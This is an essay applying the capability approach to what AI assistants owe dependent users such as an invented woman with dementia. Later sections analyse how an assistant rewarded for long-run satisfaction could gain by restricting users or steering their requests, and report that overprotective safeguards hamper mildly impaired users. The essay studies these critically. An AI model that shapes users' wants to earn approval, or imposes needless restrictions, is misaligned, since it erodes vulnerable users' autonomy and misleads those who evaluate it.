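# Using the capability approach to define what an AI assistant owes dependent users

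## Capabilities, functionings and dependent users

The capability approach, a framework in philosophy and economics, judges how well people live by what they are really able to do and be, rather than by what they own or how satisfied they feel. Amartya Sen first stated the idea in *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford University. Martha Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) sets out the most influential theory of justice based on it. The United Nations Development Programme has used the approach since 1990 to compare countries, and *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies Nussbaum's version to AI. A narrower question is whether the approach gives an AI assistant a workable aim for users who depend on it.

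Ruth, an invented user, is 78, has early Alzheimer's disease and lives alone. She loves cooking for friends and dislikes being watched. She uses a general AI assistant for shopping, bills, medication reminders and company, and her daughter Anna worries about her safety. Her situation is common. According to *AI-Care* (2026), at least a quarter of older adults with Alzheimer's or a related dementia live alone, and adult children often organise their parents' days from a distance.

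Suppose Ruth wants to have four friends to dinner on Saturday, but last month she left a pan on a lit stove. The assistant could only order the ingredients, suggest a restaurant, alert Anna, or order the ingredients and offer to take Ruth through the recipe with a timer. The right choice depends on the assistant's aim. It might aim to give Ruth what she wants (preference satisfaction) or to make her life go well (welfare, which *Positive Alignment* (2026) develops as flourishing). On the capability approach, it would aim to preserve what she is able to do and be.

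### Why equal resources do not give equal lives

Sen's argument starts from a man who cannot walk. The philosopher John Rawls compared people by their share of "primary goods", the things any rational person would want. By that measure, the man is no worse off than his neighbours if he has the same income, rights and liberties, but he still cannot get about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains that he may even be worse off twice over, because a wheelchair costs money that others can spend on their own ends. He has a claim to help even if he is cheerful. Sen concluded that the usual measures leave out "a person being able to do certain basic things".

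A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as seeing friends or being well fed. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. *Conversion factors* are the personal, social or environmental conditions that determine whether a person can turn a resource into a functioning. In the standard example, a bicycle gives someone mobility only if she has learned to ride, the roads are decent and custom lets her cycle.

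Ruth has money for groceries, a good kitchen and her friends' telephone numbers. Whether she can use these to host a dinner depends on a personal factor, her ability to remember where she is in a recipe. It also depends on whether her friends still accept invitations from someone with her diagnosis, whether the shop is nearby and whether the stove turns itself off.

An assistant can act at several points in this chain. *Envisioning Communities* (2021), which applies the approach to AI projects with social aims, describes how AI can change a person's own characteristics, supply an external resource or alter her surroundings, and how it can reduce her options as well as expand them. A recipe read aloud step by step is a resource that makes up for Ruth's failing memory, while practice at recalling the recipe would train the memory itself. An alert to Anna each time the stove goes on would change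 Ruth's surroundings, possibly for the worse, since Ruth might give up cooking to avoid being watched. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which turns the approach into a formal model, adds that repairing a deficit is not enough unless the repair lets the person pursue her own projects. By that standard, getting groceries as far as the hall is not yet much help to a woman who wanted to give a dinner party.

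Two people can have the same functioning but different capabilities. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, compares Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India, with a famine victim. The two were equally undernourished, but Gandhi could have eaten. Similarly, nothing is wrong if Ruth skips lunch because she had a late breakfast, but she has lost a capability if she skips it because she has lost track of the day. A record of her meals would look the same in both cases, which illustrates why capabilities are difficult to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionings are almost always easier to observe.

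Sen and Nussbaum nevertheless make capabilities the goal, because that leaves the choice with the person. Nussbaum sees "a huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the capability for health, since only the second respects how people choose to live. Others disagree, including the philosopher Richard Arneson, who would have governments push people into healthy habits. Most writers accept that others must protect a person's nutrition and health directly when advanced dementia has taken away the ability to choose.

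Capabilities come in sets, and it matters for an assistant which ones a person can have together. A poor single parent may be able to hold a job or look after her children, but not both. Ruth can live alone, she can cook for friends, and she can be safe from burns, but it is harder to tell whether she can have all three together with nobody watching.

The other is a limit that Sen himself put on the idea. He imagines that Natasha has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to do so. She does what she wanted, but they have still violated her freedom. Sen argues that capabilities describe opportunities and cannot deal adequately with the fairness of the process. If, without asking Ruth, the assistant buys the fish she would have picked, her dinner is the same but she has not chosen it. An aim for assistants based only on capabilities would miss this, so it must also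 cover how decisions are made.

### The ten central capabilities

Sen has never drawn up a complete list of the capabilities that matter. Nussbaum has. She holds that a life with dignity requires ten *central capabilities*:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, enough food, adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, sexual and reproductive choice.
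4. Senses, imagination and thought: using an educated mind, and expressing it freely.
5. Emotions: love, grief, gratitude and justified anger, without crippling fear.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting on one's own plans.
7. Affiliation: living with and towards others, with self-respect and equal worth.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
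9. Play: laughter, games, recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property, seeking work on equal terms.

Each capability on Nussbaum's list has a *threshold*, the minimum level to which a person is entitled. Nussbaum leaves its exact height to each nation, but asks for one that is demanding without being utopian. She holds that below the threshold, neither money nor a large amount of another capability can make up for the shortfall. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* reads her as allowing additions to the list but no removals.

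When two capabilities conflict and someone must fall below a threshold, Nussbaum calls the choice tragic because every option wrongs somebody, even if one is clearly better. She advises looking for a change that would remove the conflict. Poor parents in India have often kept children out of school because the family needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the lost wages, and illiteracy there virtually disappeared. Similarly, Ruth's safety conflicts with her cooking as long as her stove can burn the house down. An automatic shut-off removes most of that conflict without a camera.

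Nussbaum argues that two of the ten capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, organise the rest, and that the others fall short of dignity unless these two run through them. People who are well nourished but have no say in planning their own health and food "are being taken care of the way we take care of infants". This is the strongest objection on the list to a purely protective assistant, one that keeps Ruth fed, medicated and solvent while it makes every decision. Ruth's dislike of surveillance is harder to place because privacy has no heading of its own. Nussbaum mentions unwarranted search under control over one's environment, and elsewhere ties privacy in health care to affiliation, so a designer would have to argue from these to a rule about cameras in kitchens.

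Nussbaum also distinguishes three levels of capability. *Basic capabilities* are the innate faculties that make later development possible. (Sen uses the same phrase differently, for the freedom to do the few things that keep a person out of serious deprivation.) *Internal capabilities* are developed traits and skills, such as Ruth's knowledge of her recipes. *Combined capabilities* are internal capabilities together with outside conditions that let the person use them, and the threshold applies to these. Ruth's skill as a cook is a combined capability only while she has ingredients, a usable kitchen and guests who can get to her. An assistant mostly works on those outside conditions, but they also affect internal capabilities. Nussbaum points out that people can lose an internal capability when they have no occasion to use it.

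### Who decides what goes on the list

Sen deliberately refuses to endorse a fixed list of capabilities. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* he says that he cannot see how anyone could choose the items and their weights without knowing what the list is for, and that a list drawn from pure theory would prevent the public from helping to decide what belongs on it. He accepts lists made for a particular purpose and has used several himself, but he objects to "one pre-determined canonical list" that is complete and closed to revision.

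Nussbaum answers that anyone who uses capabilities to make law has to decide which ones matter. Human beings are born with a capacity for cruelty as well as for thought, and no one wants a society to nurture both. Her list is less rigid than Sen's phrase suggests, since she offers it as a proposal, keeps it abstract and expects each country to fill in the detail. Both positions have weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sen has never explained in detail how the public choice would work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* reports that the philosopher Susan Okin was suspicious that Nussbaum's list had barely changed after years of discussion across cultures.

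People can sometimes agree on which option is better without agreeing on the weights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Sen's reasoning with four people who value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. If *w* is this weight, one unit of literacy with two of health scores *w* + 2, and two of literacy with one of health scores 2*w* + 1. The first sum is larger whenever *w* is below 1, so all four people prefer the first package. Their disagreement prevents a shared ranking only when the order of the options depends on which of the four weights is used.

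Both positions need adjusting before they apply to an assistant. A developer could already check an assistant's effects on Ruth against Nussbaum's ten headings, but Nussbaum wrote them as claims on governments, with courts and legislatures to specify them, and a software company has no comparable standing. Sen relies on public reasoning, and it is unclear which public should do the reasoning when one product serves people in dozens of countries. His position does fit better with Ruth's *considered values*, meaning what she holds on informed reflection to make her life good. Cooking for friends ranks high among these, and gardening may not be one of them. A sensible compromise might be to use Nussbaum's list to protect a minimum and let the user's considered values settle most of what lies above it.

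### Four kinds of dependence

A *dependent user* relies on an assistant for something important and could not easily replace it or check its work. Ruth, for example, cannot check a reminder to take her evening tablet if she does not remember whether she has taken it. An accountant who relies on an assistant to draft tax returns is not a dependent user, because she can check the figures.

The difficulty of replacement is related to *capability security*, an idea Nussbaum takes from the political theorists Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, who argue that people must be able to count on having a capability in the future. Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who lived for a time on a loan from her brothers. She had real opportunities, but her brothers could call in the loan at any time. A user is in much the same position if the provider can reprice, alter or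 withdraw the assistant.

Dependence has several sources, and they call for different help.

Ruth's dependence comes from progressive cognitive decline. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a paper describing a medication robot, reports that clinicians classify such decline as dementia once it affects independence in daily activities. It puts the number of Americans over 65 with Alzheimer's or a related dementia at 6.9 million in 2024. A person in this group has decades of settled values and habits to draw on, but her abilities are shrinking. Help that suits her this year may be too little next year, and help designed for next year is too much now.

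Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this mismatch in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, a study of how 45 people with mild, moderate or severe cognitive impairment used generative AI for health questions, memory training and company. Safeguards such as limits on what the system would answer, or a caregiver's oversight, supported people with severe impairment but restricted people with mild impairment. The researchers interviewed 31 of the participants, all with mild or moderate impairment, and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14, who included every severe case. The finding that protection suits severe impairment therefore reflects what caregivers think. Meng and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the conflict between safety and autonomy does not disappear as impairment progresses and only becomes harder to see.

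Lifelong intellectual disability is different because there is no earlier, more able self whose values could guide the assistant, and because the person's abilities may still be growing. Nussbaum gives the example of schooling for children with Down syndrome. She grants that many might be content without it, but argues that leaving their minds undeveloped would fail to respect their dignity. Her goal is for people with cognitive disabilities to have the same set of capabilities as everyone else, although a surrogate may have to exercise some of them for the person. Whether the threshold makes sense for someone who could never reach it is a separate, hard problem. Meng and colleagues also draw on the "dignity of risk", a phrase used by Tanis and Lewis, who argue that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and accept reasonable risks.

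A person with a physical or communication disability may need as much help as Ruth but have no difficulty making decisions. The assistant's job is then to carry out or pass on her decisions, and the worst mistake is to treat her as confused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disabled woman who can go out whenever she wants because one of her many friends will always take her. On the usual account, she has the capability to move about. The philosopher John Alexander disagrees because she depends on other people's goodwill. He would count her as fully mobile only if she had a legal right to help or her own adapted vehicle. An assistant could free her from relying on favours, but she could also end up needing its permission too.

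People with no impairment can also come to depend on an assistant by using it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, describes both emotional dependency, in which the system replaces support that once came from other people, and cognitive reliance, in which it replaces the user's own judgment or supervision. Of the 54 dependency incidents it covers, 49 involved systems with little autonomy, which users mostly came to rely on by confiding in them or asking them for advice. In the other five, users had watched an agent perform well for so long that they stopped supervising it.

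*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, describes a group of users who turned to the system compulsively for help with medicine, law, parenting and work. They made remarks such as "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and asked whether to shower or eat first. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults who feel dependent on chatbots describe needing them for everything and feeling distressed when they are unavailable. These accounts show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is or whether the users have lost an ability or only the habit of using it.

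One person can have more than one of these four sources of dependence. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) warn against sorting users into fixed vulnerable groups. Their example, who resembles Ruth, is a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. A system with separate rules for the old, the ill and the isolated must either apply the strictest, so that restrictions accumulate, or apply whichever comes first, which is arbitrary. They would have designers assess the user's situation instead and treat group membership as one piece of evidence. They also adopt the term *pathogenic vulnerability* for harm caused by the protection itself, as when a system meant to relieve loneliness displaces friends who would have relieved it better.

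Ruth faces this risk. Her disease makes her rely on the assistant for reminders, and she may also be learning to rely on it for company and for paying bills she could still pay herself. It is hard to tell from outside whether she has lost an ability to the disease or has stopped practising it, and only in the second case would it be better to help her less.

### What makes an alignment target workable

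An *alignment target* is the standard for judging whether an AI system behaves rightly towards people. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) repeats five candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Capabilities would be a sixth, probably closest to interests. Großmann insists that developers must fix the target beforehand, because nobody can test the claim that a system is aligned if every bad outcome counts afterwards as proof of misalignment. If Ruth burns her hand on Saturday, the burn alone would not show that the assistant was wrong to help her cook.

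Großmann doubts that any target drawn from human values can be stable, or that anyone can guarantee a system will meet it in open-ended use, but he accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. A target can therefore be "workable" without a guarantee that the system will always meet it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define an alignment target as a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. They ask that it be fine-grained, generalisable, scalable, robust, legitimate and auditable. Some of these criteria concern how to gather values from a whole population. For an assistant with dependent users, it matters most that the target yields verdicts, covers these users, can be measured and is hard to game.

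To give verdicts, a target must favour some actions over others in a particular case. "Support Ruth's flourishing" does not settle whether to order the fish. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly criticise short lists of high-level principles because readers can interpret them in many ways. A target need not rank every pair of options, as the example of literacy and health showed, but it must rank enough of the pairs that come up.

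The target has to work for all four kinds of dependence, including people who cannot put their values into words, and many otherwise attractive proposals are likely to struggle with this. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about their values and then asked the participants which of two values was wiser. Nearly nine in ten felt well represented. Someone with advanced dementia or very little speech could hardly have taken part. The study's test of legitimacy is also hard to apply to such a person, because it requires those affected to recognise and endorse the values.

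Measurement means that someone other than the developer can find out whether the assistant has met the target. Ruth's missed lunch shows why this is difficult. Telling whether she chose to skip it or couldn't manage it depends on knowing her reasons, and may also require more monitoring than she would accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old objection to the capability approach that collecting such detailed information about people's lives can itself be invasive.

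The danger of gaming is known as Goodhart's law. When a system optimises a stand-in for the real goal, the two can diverge. Großmann cites experiments in which stronger optimisation first improved results by the true standard and then made them worse. A crude count of options would be easy to game, since a choice among ten brands of washing powder adds ten options to Ruth's life but almost nothing to her freedom. More subtly, a system can change the preferences by which people later judge it, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*. If months of pleasant conversation leave Ruth preferring the assistant to her friends, the assistant will have succeeded by a target based on her current wishes. A capability target would still require that she could have four people to dinner if she wanted to. But an assistant could also score well on a careless version of that target, by drafting weekly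 invitations that Ruth has no means of following up.

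## Preference satisfaction and welfare as rival aims

Preference satisfaction is the most familiar aim for an assistant. The assistant does well if Ruth gets what she prefers, whatever her reasons (the actual form), or what she would prefer if she knew the facts and thought clearly (the informed form). An assistant that aims at welfare instead may have to give her something she would not have asked for.

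### Actual and informed preferences

One way to learn what people prefer is to watch what they choose. The economist Paul Samuelson treated a preference as only what a choice reveals. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel acknowledges that this approach is attractive for AI because a system can observe behaviour directly. But he objects that people sometimes want what harms them, that they have preferences about how others should behave, and that they adapt their preferences to what they can get.

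Nussbaum points out in *Women and Human Development* that choices also need interpreting. If Ruth orders a frozen pie instead of fish, she may want pie, she may have forgotten that friends are coming, or she may have become afraid of the stove. An observer has to know something about her aims to tell which explanation is right, but the method was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed the best-known version of the informed-preference view. He defined a person's "true" preferences as those they would have if they had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. This works well for simple mistakes. For example, Ruth wants the fish in her fridge, but she would not want it if she knew it had gone off.

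Appealing to informed preferences works less well for the disease itself. A Ruth who always reasoned with the greatest care would not have Alzheimer's, so she would not need a kitchen timer. A defender of informed preferences could instead ask what a clear-headed Ruth would want for her actual, forgetful self. That is a better question, but nobody can observe the answer. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, calls idealised preferences attractive in theory but not practically computable.

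### How AI systems learn preferences

Chatbot developers mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. The developer fits a *reward model*, a program that predicts these verdicts, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that the people comparing answers usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows instructions, rather than what they want for their own lives. Pooling many raters' verdicts amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Ruth's verdict would be one vote among many, most of them from people without dementia.

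A developer can also train an assistant on users' own approval. This is closer to preference satisfaction, but *Positive Alignment* warns that users may prefer flattery to truth. Users also sometimes rate harmful conversations highly.

To infer how much people value their options from the choices they make, researchers often assume *Boltzmann rationality*. Under this assumption, the probability that someone chooses an option *c* is proportional to exp(β E[*U*(*c*)]), where E[*U*(*c*)] is the value they can expect from it and β measures how reliably they choose what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the option with the highest expected value.

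With only two options, the probabilities depend on β multiplied by the difference in value. Suppose Ruth picks fish over soup 73% of the time. That fits a β of 1 and a difference of 1, but it also fits a β of 0.25 and a difference of 4. An assistant cannot tell from her choices alone whether she mildly prefers fish and chooses carefully, or loves fish and often gets muddled over the shopping list. She might even prefer soup and tend to choose against her own wishes, a difficulty that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit to Armstrong and Mindermann. The assistant needs to know something else about Ruth to rule out any of these explanations, and her illness makes it unsafe to assume that β is the same in the evening as in the morning.

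*Assistance games*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out in 2016, make this uncertainty part of the machine's task. The person and the machine both aim to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine assigns a probability to each thing the person might want, revises the probabilities as it observes what the person does and says, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

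Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Ruth wants to cook on Saturday and a 40% chance that she wants a restaurant. A right guess is worth 1, a wrong guess is worth −1, and asking subtracts 0.1 because it interrupts her. Acting on the better guess has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant defers to Ruth by asking, even without a separate rule requiring it.

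The assistant defers only while it is unsure. Once it is more than 95% sure, buying the fish without asking has the higher expected value, so it does that. This simple form of the game also takes Ruth's reward as given. If she has stopped wanting to cook because cooking has become impossible, a machine that infers her wishes perfectly will help her live without cooking.

### Welfare and flourishing

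*Positive Alignment*, by researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, sorts theories of welfare into four families. One equates welfare with fulfilled desires, so preference satisfaction can itself be a theory of welfare, and its rivals in this section are the other three families.

*Hedonic* theories equate welfare with pleasure, contentment and the absence of suffering. An assistant with this aim would attend to Ruth's mood, and would have no reason to prefer that she spend an evening with her friends rather than with a chatbot if she enjoyed both equally. *Objective list* theories hold that some things, such as close relationships, accomplishment and an understanding of the world, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. *Perfectionist* theories hold that the good life consists in the excellent use of human capacities, including courage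 and practical wisdom.

Nussbaum's ten central capabilities look like an objective list of what is good for people, but they are opportunities, which people can choose not to use. By this standard, a user who could see her friends but prefers to stay in lacks nothing.

The paper proposes that AI should actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm. It argues that safety work sets only a minimum standard, because a model can respect every prohibition and still subtly harm a person over years of use. Supporting flourishing risks paternalism, so the paper proposes that flourishing should be "user-authored". One user might want a system that simply follows instructions, while another might authorise a system to remind her of her long-term aims when she is about to act against them. The system should act like a good doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice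 to her.

The proposal deliberately treats the four families as parts of one complex whole rather than choosing among them. It concedes that they do not reliably rise and fall together and that people trade them off differently at different stages of life. When Ruth's pleasure, friendships and health conflict over Saturday's dinner, only she can settle the matter, through her own authorship. The proposal is therefore strongest for people who can say what they want their lives to be like, which many dependent users find hard.

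### The adaptive-preference argument

Suppose that Anna, frightened by the pan, has the stove disconnected and asks the assistant to order ready meals. Ruth is furious for two months. By spring she says that the meals are fine and that she never liked the washing-up, and she gives the assistant top marks. Capability theorists would call her new wish an *adaptive preference*, one that has shrunk to fit the few options she has. Their argument against satisfaction as an aim has three premises:

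1. The satisfaction of dependent people can shrink to fit the restrictions they live under.
2. An assistant judged by satisfaction can then gain by restricting them.
3. A good aim does not reward that.

Sen's evidence that deprived people come to be satisfied with less is a 1944 survey of widows and widowers in India, taken after the Great Bengal Famine. Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reports that only 2.5% of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent, against 48.5% of the widowers, although the widows were worse nourished and had more illnesses related to poor nutrition. Officials who relied on these answers would have sent doctors to the widowers.

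Nussbaum describes the reverse process. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food and petitioned the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent rose as their lives improved, so anyone who judged the programme by satisfaction might have closed it. An assistant that told Ruth about stoves with an automatic shut-off could get lower satisfaction ratings for the same reason.

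The philosopher Jon Elster, who introduced the term, explained the mechanism with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster finds such a preference suspect because it forms unnoticed, without reflection or control. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from desires that someone else has induced by manipulation. On his definition, Ruth's change of heart is adaptive if it simply happened to her. If the assistant had set out to talk her out of cooking, the change would not be adaptive, and would probably be worse.

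Nussbaum finds Elster's test too broad. Children who want to fly like birds, or to be the best opera singer in the world, mostly drop the wish without reflection and are no worse off. She argues that some adaptations are troubling because of what the person has given up, so identifying them requires a theory of which goods matter, and her list of capabilities provides one.

### Preferences or expectations

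Defenders of informed preferences reply that these stories concern desires rather than preferences. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (Baber, 2017) distinguishes a desire, which a person feels, from a preference, which is a disposition to choose one thing over another given adequate information. The fox stopped craving the grapes but jumped for them as soon as he could reach them, so he had preferred them all along.

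Baber applies this to Jayamma, a woman in Nussbaum's book who hauled bricks for less than the men earned and did not protest. On Baber's reading, Jayamma would most like a better job, then her present job without bitterness, and last her present job with bitterness. She cannot get the better job, so she sensibly spares herself the bitterness. Ruth may rank her options the same way, with a working stove at the top. Her calm would then show only that she has made the best of what she has.

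A practical test on this account is to reconnect the stove and see whether she cooks. The test is imperfect for someone with Alzheimer's, who may not take up an offer because she has forgotten it. But it allows for real changes in what a person wants. Baber's example is the hostages in a Stockholm bank in 1973, who grew attached to their captors and did not want rescue when it came. Baber thinks such cases are rare.

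She also cites surveys in which the share of Nigerian women who said it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. She suggests that many of the women had been reporting the local rules and had since learned that other people live differently. The figures fit Nussbaum's account about as well, because learning about other ways of life may also change what people value.

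Nussbaum and Baber can both be right about what matters most for an assistant. Whatever has happened to Ruth's underlying preferences, her mood and ratings have adjusted to her restrictions, and those are what a developer can easily collect. The premise that satisfaction shrinks to fit a person's restrictions therefore counts against training on approval and against simple hedonic measures, but not against using fully informed preferences, if anyone can find out what they are.

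Nussbaum doubts that information alone will produce better preferences. An organisation of self-employed women in Ahmedabad showed its members videos of women doing daring new work, which gave them the confidence to try it. Videos can also teach women to stay indoors and put up with abuse. She argues that anyone who counts the first lesson as a correction, but not the second, must already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good.

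Nussbaum finds the same hidden value judgment in the philosopher Richard Brandt, who defined rational desires as those that survive "cognitive psychotherapy", a long, supposedly value-free confrontation with the facts. Brandt expected it to cure the exaggerated thrift of a rich man who ate stale bread because he had grown up poor. But calling his thrift exaggerated requires some view of how much thrift is reasonable. If the informed chooser must also be free from fear and have a sense of her own worth, Nussbaum expects her to choose much of what is on the capability list. The informed-preference theory then comes close to the capability approach and is no longer neutral about what is good.

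### Disabled people's contentment

Discounting contentment can wrong disabled people. They often say that their lives go well, and others often refuse to believe them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that the capability approach gives this disbelief a theoretical justification. As Begon reports the objection, Nussbaum must regard a physically disabled life as falling short in some central capability, such as bodily health or the use of the senses. Anyone who is glad to live such a life then appears to have an adaptive preference, so her testimony is discounted. The reasoning may also be circular, since the list of central capabilities rests on what people with reliable preferences agree on, and their preferences count as reliable only if they favour the list.

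The objection rests on the question that Barnes (2009) puts at the centre of debates about disability, whether it makes a life different or makes it worse. In an interview for Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer's *New Podcast Release*, she says that disability is almost never insignificant, but that some disabilities lack the robust connection with lower well-being that loneliness, victimisation and despair have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* calls for definitions of disability that leave the question open by not including harm in the meaning of the word.

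Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* keeps the idea of adaptive preference but redefines it. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such a preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing, must have formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and must be one that we believe the person might give up after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. A person can meet this definition without being irrational.

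Khader also warns of three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that someone making the best of bad options wants those options. They overlook the trade-offs that circumstances impose, as when a woman risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and safety by refusing her husband. And they confuse an unfamiliar way of living with a deprived one. An assistant could make any of these mistakes about a user who lives on ready meals. Khader's remedy is to start from a vague and minimal idea of flourishing and work out with the person what it would mean for her. The reviewer asks why a reasonable choice under bad conditions should count as an adaptive preference.

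Begon gives the most useful answer to Barnes. She distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to what she is owed as a matter of justice, and a preference can be one without being the other. An Indian widow who went hungry so that her children could eat, and who expected them to look after her later, may have judged her interests well. Her contentment is still no reason to send the doctor elsewhere. Begon calls such preferences "justice adaptive". They show that someone has lacked an opportunity, but she need not have reasoned badly.

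She would set aside a person's verdict that a central capability is unimportant only if the person formed it without having had that capability. She thinks this wouldn't rule out the verdicts of most blind and deaf people, because they use their senses in other ways and because most of what they lack comes from buildings, schools and attitudes that society could change. Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different because they remove central capabilities whatever society does. Stramondo (2021) agrees in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that neither of the main accounts of adaptive preference supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

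Begon confines her argument to physical disability, and Ruth's case shows where it needs more work. Ruth cooked for decades, so she has had the opportunity she now dismisses, and her dismissal should count. But she came to dismiss it after the stove stopped working, when she no longer had the capability. The case is easier for a man with a lifelong intellectual disability who sees no point in handling his own money, because he has never had the chance to do so.

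Begon distinguishes using preferences as evidence of what people are owed from using them to decide what a person does with her opportunities. Capability theorists rarely want to override preferences in the second case. For an assistant, this suggests that Ruth's contentment in the spring is a poor reason to leave the stove disconnected. If someone reconnects it safely and she still prefers the ready meals, the assistant should order them.

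### Whether restriction pays

Whether an assistant gains by causing users to want less depends on how quickly they adapt and on the period over which training counts their ratings. Suppose Ruth's monthly rating averages 7 out of 10 while she cooks with the assistant's help, because some dinners go wrong. If the stove is disconnected, her rating drops to 4 for two months and then settles at 8. Over three months, helping her cook earns the assistant 21 points and restricting her earns it 16. The totals are equal after eight months, and after a year restricting her has earned more, 88 points to 84.

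An assistant whose training rewards only the next reply would therefore have little reason to restrict her, but one whose training rewards satisfaction over a long relationship would have a reason. So would a developer who keeps whichever version of a product has the happiest users after a year. Neither has to intend any harm. *Positive Alignment* calls for longer studies of how AI affects people. These are surely necessary, but a longer study that tracked only mood would favour the dead stove. People with more severe impairments may stop complaining sooner, which would shorten the period when restricting them lowers satisfaction.

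Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar incentive formally. If a system's reward *R*(*s*, *c*) depends on the situation *s* and the context *c*, such as the user's current instruction, and the system maximises the sum of this reward over time, it has an incentive to bring about the contexts that yield the most reward. For instance, it could persuade the user to ask for things that are easier to provide, such as a frozen pie instead of a successful dinner for five. This is one way to produce Großmann's performative target shift, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that a standard of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish shaping people's wants in this way from respecting their agency. These arguments show that the incentive exists, but not how often assistants act on it.

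The last premise, that a good aim does not reward restriction, is too strong. Ruth will lose some abilities whatever anyone does, and helping her accept the loss would be kind. A strict hedonist would add that if she is truly happier without the stove, nobody has wronged her. Baber has a good answer, which is that changing one's life to fit one's preferences is better, other things being equal, than changing one's feelings to fit one's life. A dieter who no longer craves cheese would still be better off if cheese were not fattening. A safer premise is that a good aim does not reward an assistant for removing, or failing to restore, an important option that it could reasonably have kept open. Users' reported satisfaction fails this weaker test as well.

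### Well-being and agency

Welfare theories have a separate weakness that doesn't depend on preferences adapting. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her *agency*, her pursuit of the goals she has reason to value, including goals that don't improve her own life. The mother who goes hungry for her children sacrifices her well-being for such a goal. Ruth might insist on giving a dinner for a newly widowed friend, knowing that a late night will leave her confused the next day. An assistant that considered only Ruth's welfare would advise against the dinner. It might also accept Anna arranging a more pleasant evening without consulting Ruth.

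A welfare theorist can add autonomy to the list of goods, as *Positive Alignment* does in its examples. But autonomy then becomes one good to weigh against the others, and enough comfort and company could compensate Ruth for having her decisions made by others. Nussbaum rules out such compensation below the threshold. Baber, by contrast, holds that self-determination matters only when it helps people get what they prefer. Ruth would then lose something when others decide for her only if she prefers to decide for herself. She probably does, but her right to be asked would depend on that preference.

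Sen also separates what people achieve from what they are free to achieve, for both well-being and agency. He usually presents capabilities as the freedom to achieve well-being. A capability aim for assistants could therefore leave out the widow's dinner too, if it counted only opportunities that benefit Ruth herself. The aim avoids this by giving weight to her considered values, which include looking after her friends.

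### Norms for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target for general assistants but do not propose welfare instead. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are not fundamental. Some values cannot be compared on a single scale, and a person torn between them may have no complete ranking for a machine to learn. Preferences also change. If the aim is to satisfy informed preferences, an assistant can follow the later preference when the change comes from learning. But this aim doesn't determine which preference to follow when someone adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment, or when their preferences simply drift, because the new preference is then no better informed than the old one. Averaging over the person's past, present and future selves still requires deciding how much each should count.

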